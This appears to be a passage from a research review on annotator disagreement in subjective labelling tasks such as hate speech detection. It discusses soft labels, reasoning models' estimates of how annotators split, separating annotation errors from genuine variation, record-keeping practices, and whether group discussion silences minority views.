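A system that adapts to individual users needs more detail than the distribution of labels provides. A figure of 0.6 could mean that 90% of one group and 30% of another, equally large group are offended, and only labels linked to annotators would reveal this. A 2025 competition called Learning With Disagreement asked entrants to predict both the distribution of labels and each annotator's label. For their entry, described in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) scored predictions by their distance from the human distribution. This avoids a drawback of cross-entropy, which gives even a perfect prediction of 0.6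 a penalty of 0.67.

Models trained on soft labels can still be less accurate on disputed items. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo trained one model on majority labels and another on soft labels from a hate speech dataset. Both were about 80% accurate on posts that annotators agreed on and 58% on the rest. Accuracy compares each prediction with a single label, though, so it can't show whether the soft-label model matched the spread of opinion better. They also found that 42.6% of the disagreement was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, which they attribute to differences in values. Their statistical test shows where the disagreement lies but not its cause, and a vague guideline could produce the same pattern.

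### Whether reasoning models anticipate disagreement

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how annotators will split when detecting hate speech, classifying emotions or choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Models received the annotation guidelines and a reminder that people might disagree, then estimated the share of annotators who would give a particular label.

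The researchers used two measures. The first was the correlation, across items, between the variance of people's labels and the variance implied by the model's estimate. For a yes/no label, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who answer yes. The variance is highest when people split evenly, so this measure shows whether a model identifies the contentious items. It misses the error when a model estimates 0.4 and the true share is 0.6, since both give a variance of 0.24. The second measure, the average gap between the estimated and true shares, detects that error.

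Ni and colleagues compared 60 setups using models of five sizes. Some were chat models trained on human feedback, which either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The others were DeepSeek-R1 models, which represented reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, as in mathematics and coding. On items where at least a third of annotators held the minority view, the R1 models' estimates were closer to the human distribution than the chat models' estimates in only 18% of comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning usually improved the chat models' estimates, but making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped.

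The differences were not large. When the prompt contained no worked examples, estimates on these contentious items were off by an average of 25 percentage points for the R1 models, 21 for chat models that reasoned and 26 for chat models that answered directly. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, because the researchers had selected items with nearly even splits, so models that hedge do better on this test. On randomly chosen items, the R1 models' estimates were closer than the chat models' in 62% of comparisons. Most of the R1 models were smaller models trained to imitate R1's output, so the results may reflect its style of reasoning as much as reinforcement learning.

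Ni and colleagues then read the reasoning for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guideline the same way, while the chat model's reasoning took annotators' different backgrounds into account.

This suggests a risk in showing such reasoning to annotators, as *ReasonScaffold* does with a model's step-by-step analysis. For the sentence about refugees, the reasoning might be that hate speech means an attack on a group, so a sentence that proposes a policy doesn't qualify. An annotator who had read the sentence as hostile might conclude that she had misapplied the rule. If she changed her label, κ would rise, but the data would lose a valid reading. This is an inference, because Ni and colleagues didn't show the reasoning to annotators. Researchers could test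 it by randomly assigning people to label with or without the reasoning and checking whether those who see it give fewer minority labels on items that had divided unassisted annotators.

Checking the reasoning for mistakes might not remove the risk. Ruiz and colleagues had a model predict each distribution ten times, and a second model graded every step of its reasoning. Choosing the prediction with the best-graded reasoning was generally no better than making a single prediction, whereas averaging all ten consistently helped. Some of the ten were much closer to the human distribution, but the grades couldn't be used to find them. Reasoning can be correct at every step and still cover only one reading of the item.

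### Equal labels with different reasons

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how often people choose the same label for different reasons, as with the vaccine tweet. It used *VariErr* and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, in which people also explained their labels. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing out that the text doesn't mention something or drawing on knowledge of the world. A second annotator sorted a sample independently, and the agreement between them (κ) was about 0.8 in both datasets.

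When all four annotators chose the same label, pairs of them gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% of the time in LiveNLI. When they chose three different labels between them, the figures were 50% and 54%. In LiveNLI, annotators who agreed on the label were therefore only slightly more likely to have reasoned alike.

In one item, an author starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and ideas about what evidence would support or contradict them. Annotators judged the claim that the hunches were unrealistic.

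| Annotator | Label | Reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Neither | The text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic |
| w7 | Contradiction | The author gave evidence, so the hunches were probably realistic |
| w8 | Contradiction | The text doesn't say that the hunches were unrealistic |

Annotators w7 and w8 gave the same label, but w8's reason is much closer to w1's than to w7's. If w8 treats every unsupported claim as contradicted, w7 and w8 will disagree on many later items. If they were the only two annotators, discussing only the items they labeled differently would not reveal this difference.

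Hong and colleagues also found that people who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, while people who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reason. They conclude that reasoning varies more than labels do. Some of this difference follows from the categories of reason, since "the text doesn't mention it" mostly goes with the label "neither". Different reasons can also be compatible, as when one person notices a wrong date and another a wrong place. Because each explanation could belong to only one category, people with compatible reasons can look further apart than they are.

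### How much disagreement is error

Supporters of the repair view can reply that much of this variation comes from carelessness, and that datasets which keep every label also keep the mistakes. *VariErr* offers a way to separate mistakes from real disagreement. Its four annotators wrote 1,933 explained labels for 500 items. In the second round, they saw all the labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They did not have to agree on a final answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation.

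By this standard, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. One annotator, for example, had apparently read a newspaper price of "5 or 6 cents" as five dollars. Removing the labels that annotators had rejected as their own mistakes raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Removing instead the labels that most of the other annotators rejected raised it to 0.69, partly because that rule deletes unpopular labels whether or not they are wrong.

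However, real variation remained after annotators reviewed their own labels. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so their corrections removed only about a third of the extra labels. The researchers drew the items from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement, so the 37.6% isn't a typical error rate. Some annotators may also have rejected a sound label after reading several explanations against it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a lower estimate of error for people's preferences between chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples in two datasets contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

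### Records that keep disagreement

A team can correct errors without discarding variation if it keeps the labels from before the discussion as well as the final ones.

| What the team stores | What it can find out later |
|---|---|
| Each annotator's first label | The original distribution, and agreement before anyone talked |
| The reason for each label | Whether a label rests on a misreading, and whether equal labels rest on the same reading |
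| Each annotator's label after discussion | Who changed, and whether changes mostly favoured the majority |
| An outcome such as "resolved" or "unresolved" | Which items should not count as having one right answer |

In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had three annotators per language judge whether 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish were toxic. An unresolved clip was classed as "cannot say" if the annotators agreed that it didn't contain enough information, as with a slur that the speaker may have reclaimed, and as "no consensus" if they still disagreed after discussion. There were 40 clips of the first kind and 8 of the second. A longer recording might settle some of the 40, but the 8 may need more than one label.

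The annotators were initially unanimous on 66% of clips, and they discussed only 7%. At least 27% of clips therefore received a majority label without discussion, even though at least one annotator had first chosen a different label. In a dataset that stored only the final labels, these clips would look no more doubtful than the unanimous ones.

Recording the source of the doubt also helps a team choose a remedy. *Judgment Sieve* separates ambiguity, where individuals are unsure, from disagreement, where they are sure of different answers. It adds context for ambiguous items and uses deliberation to write new guidelines for disputed ones. In the most disputed tenth of items, those guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for ratings of word similarity, but by only 11.2% for ratings of toxic comments. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, perhaps because it gave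 people more to interpret.

*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It compares 101 papers on subjective annotation with the practice of qualitative researchers, and recommends asking annotators for reasons, letting them add labels in their own words and inviting them to describe relevant experiences and beliefs. Teams would have to pay for the extra time, and collecting this information can compromise annotators' privacy. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which trains a model to predict each annotator's labels separately, warns that such predictions could reveal people's views on sensitive subjects. A developer could also use the predictions to find and exclude annotators who often dissent.

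Storing disagreement is not worth the effort for every task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical check of whether a task's labels are consistent with one shared answer or show stable differences between annotators. A team could run this check on a pilot sample before deciding how much of the disagreement to store.

### Whether discussion silences minority readings

People sometimes give way in a discussion without changing their minds, which psychologists call compliance. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied ways to help dissenters in 24 groups of four. They randomly made three members of each group seniors and the fourth a junior with a minority view. The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, a language model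 posted arguments against the majority's view. In another, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

The private channel led juniors to participate more but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. Counterarguments from the model itself improved the atmosphere and satisfaction. Protecting dissenters' identity may therefore not be enough to make them comfortable with dissent. The study examined how people experienced group decisions, not whether they labelled items well. It is more relevant to meetings in which a project leader discusses labels with junior staff than to crowdwork, where pseudonymous workers have no seniors to fear.

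Evidence from annotation is more encouraging, though thin. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people who labelled anti-autistic language understood one another's perspectives better after group discussions, which guidelines and examples alone had not achieved. They also proposed simplifying the labels because the team kept disagreeing about how to separate two categories. Merging those categories would remove the distinction for everyone who uses the data. Schaekermann and colleagues tested for majority pressure, but their test was too weak to settle whether it occurred.

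A better test would record each annotator's label before the discussion, the label they agree to in front of the group and a private label afterwards. If dissenters give in publicly but return to their first label in private, the discussion has silenced them. If their private label changes too, the others have probably persuaded them.
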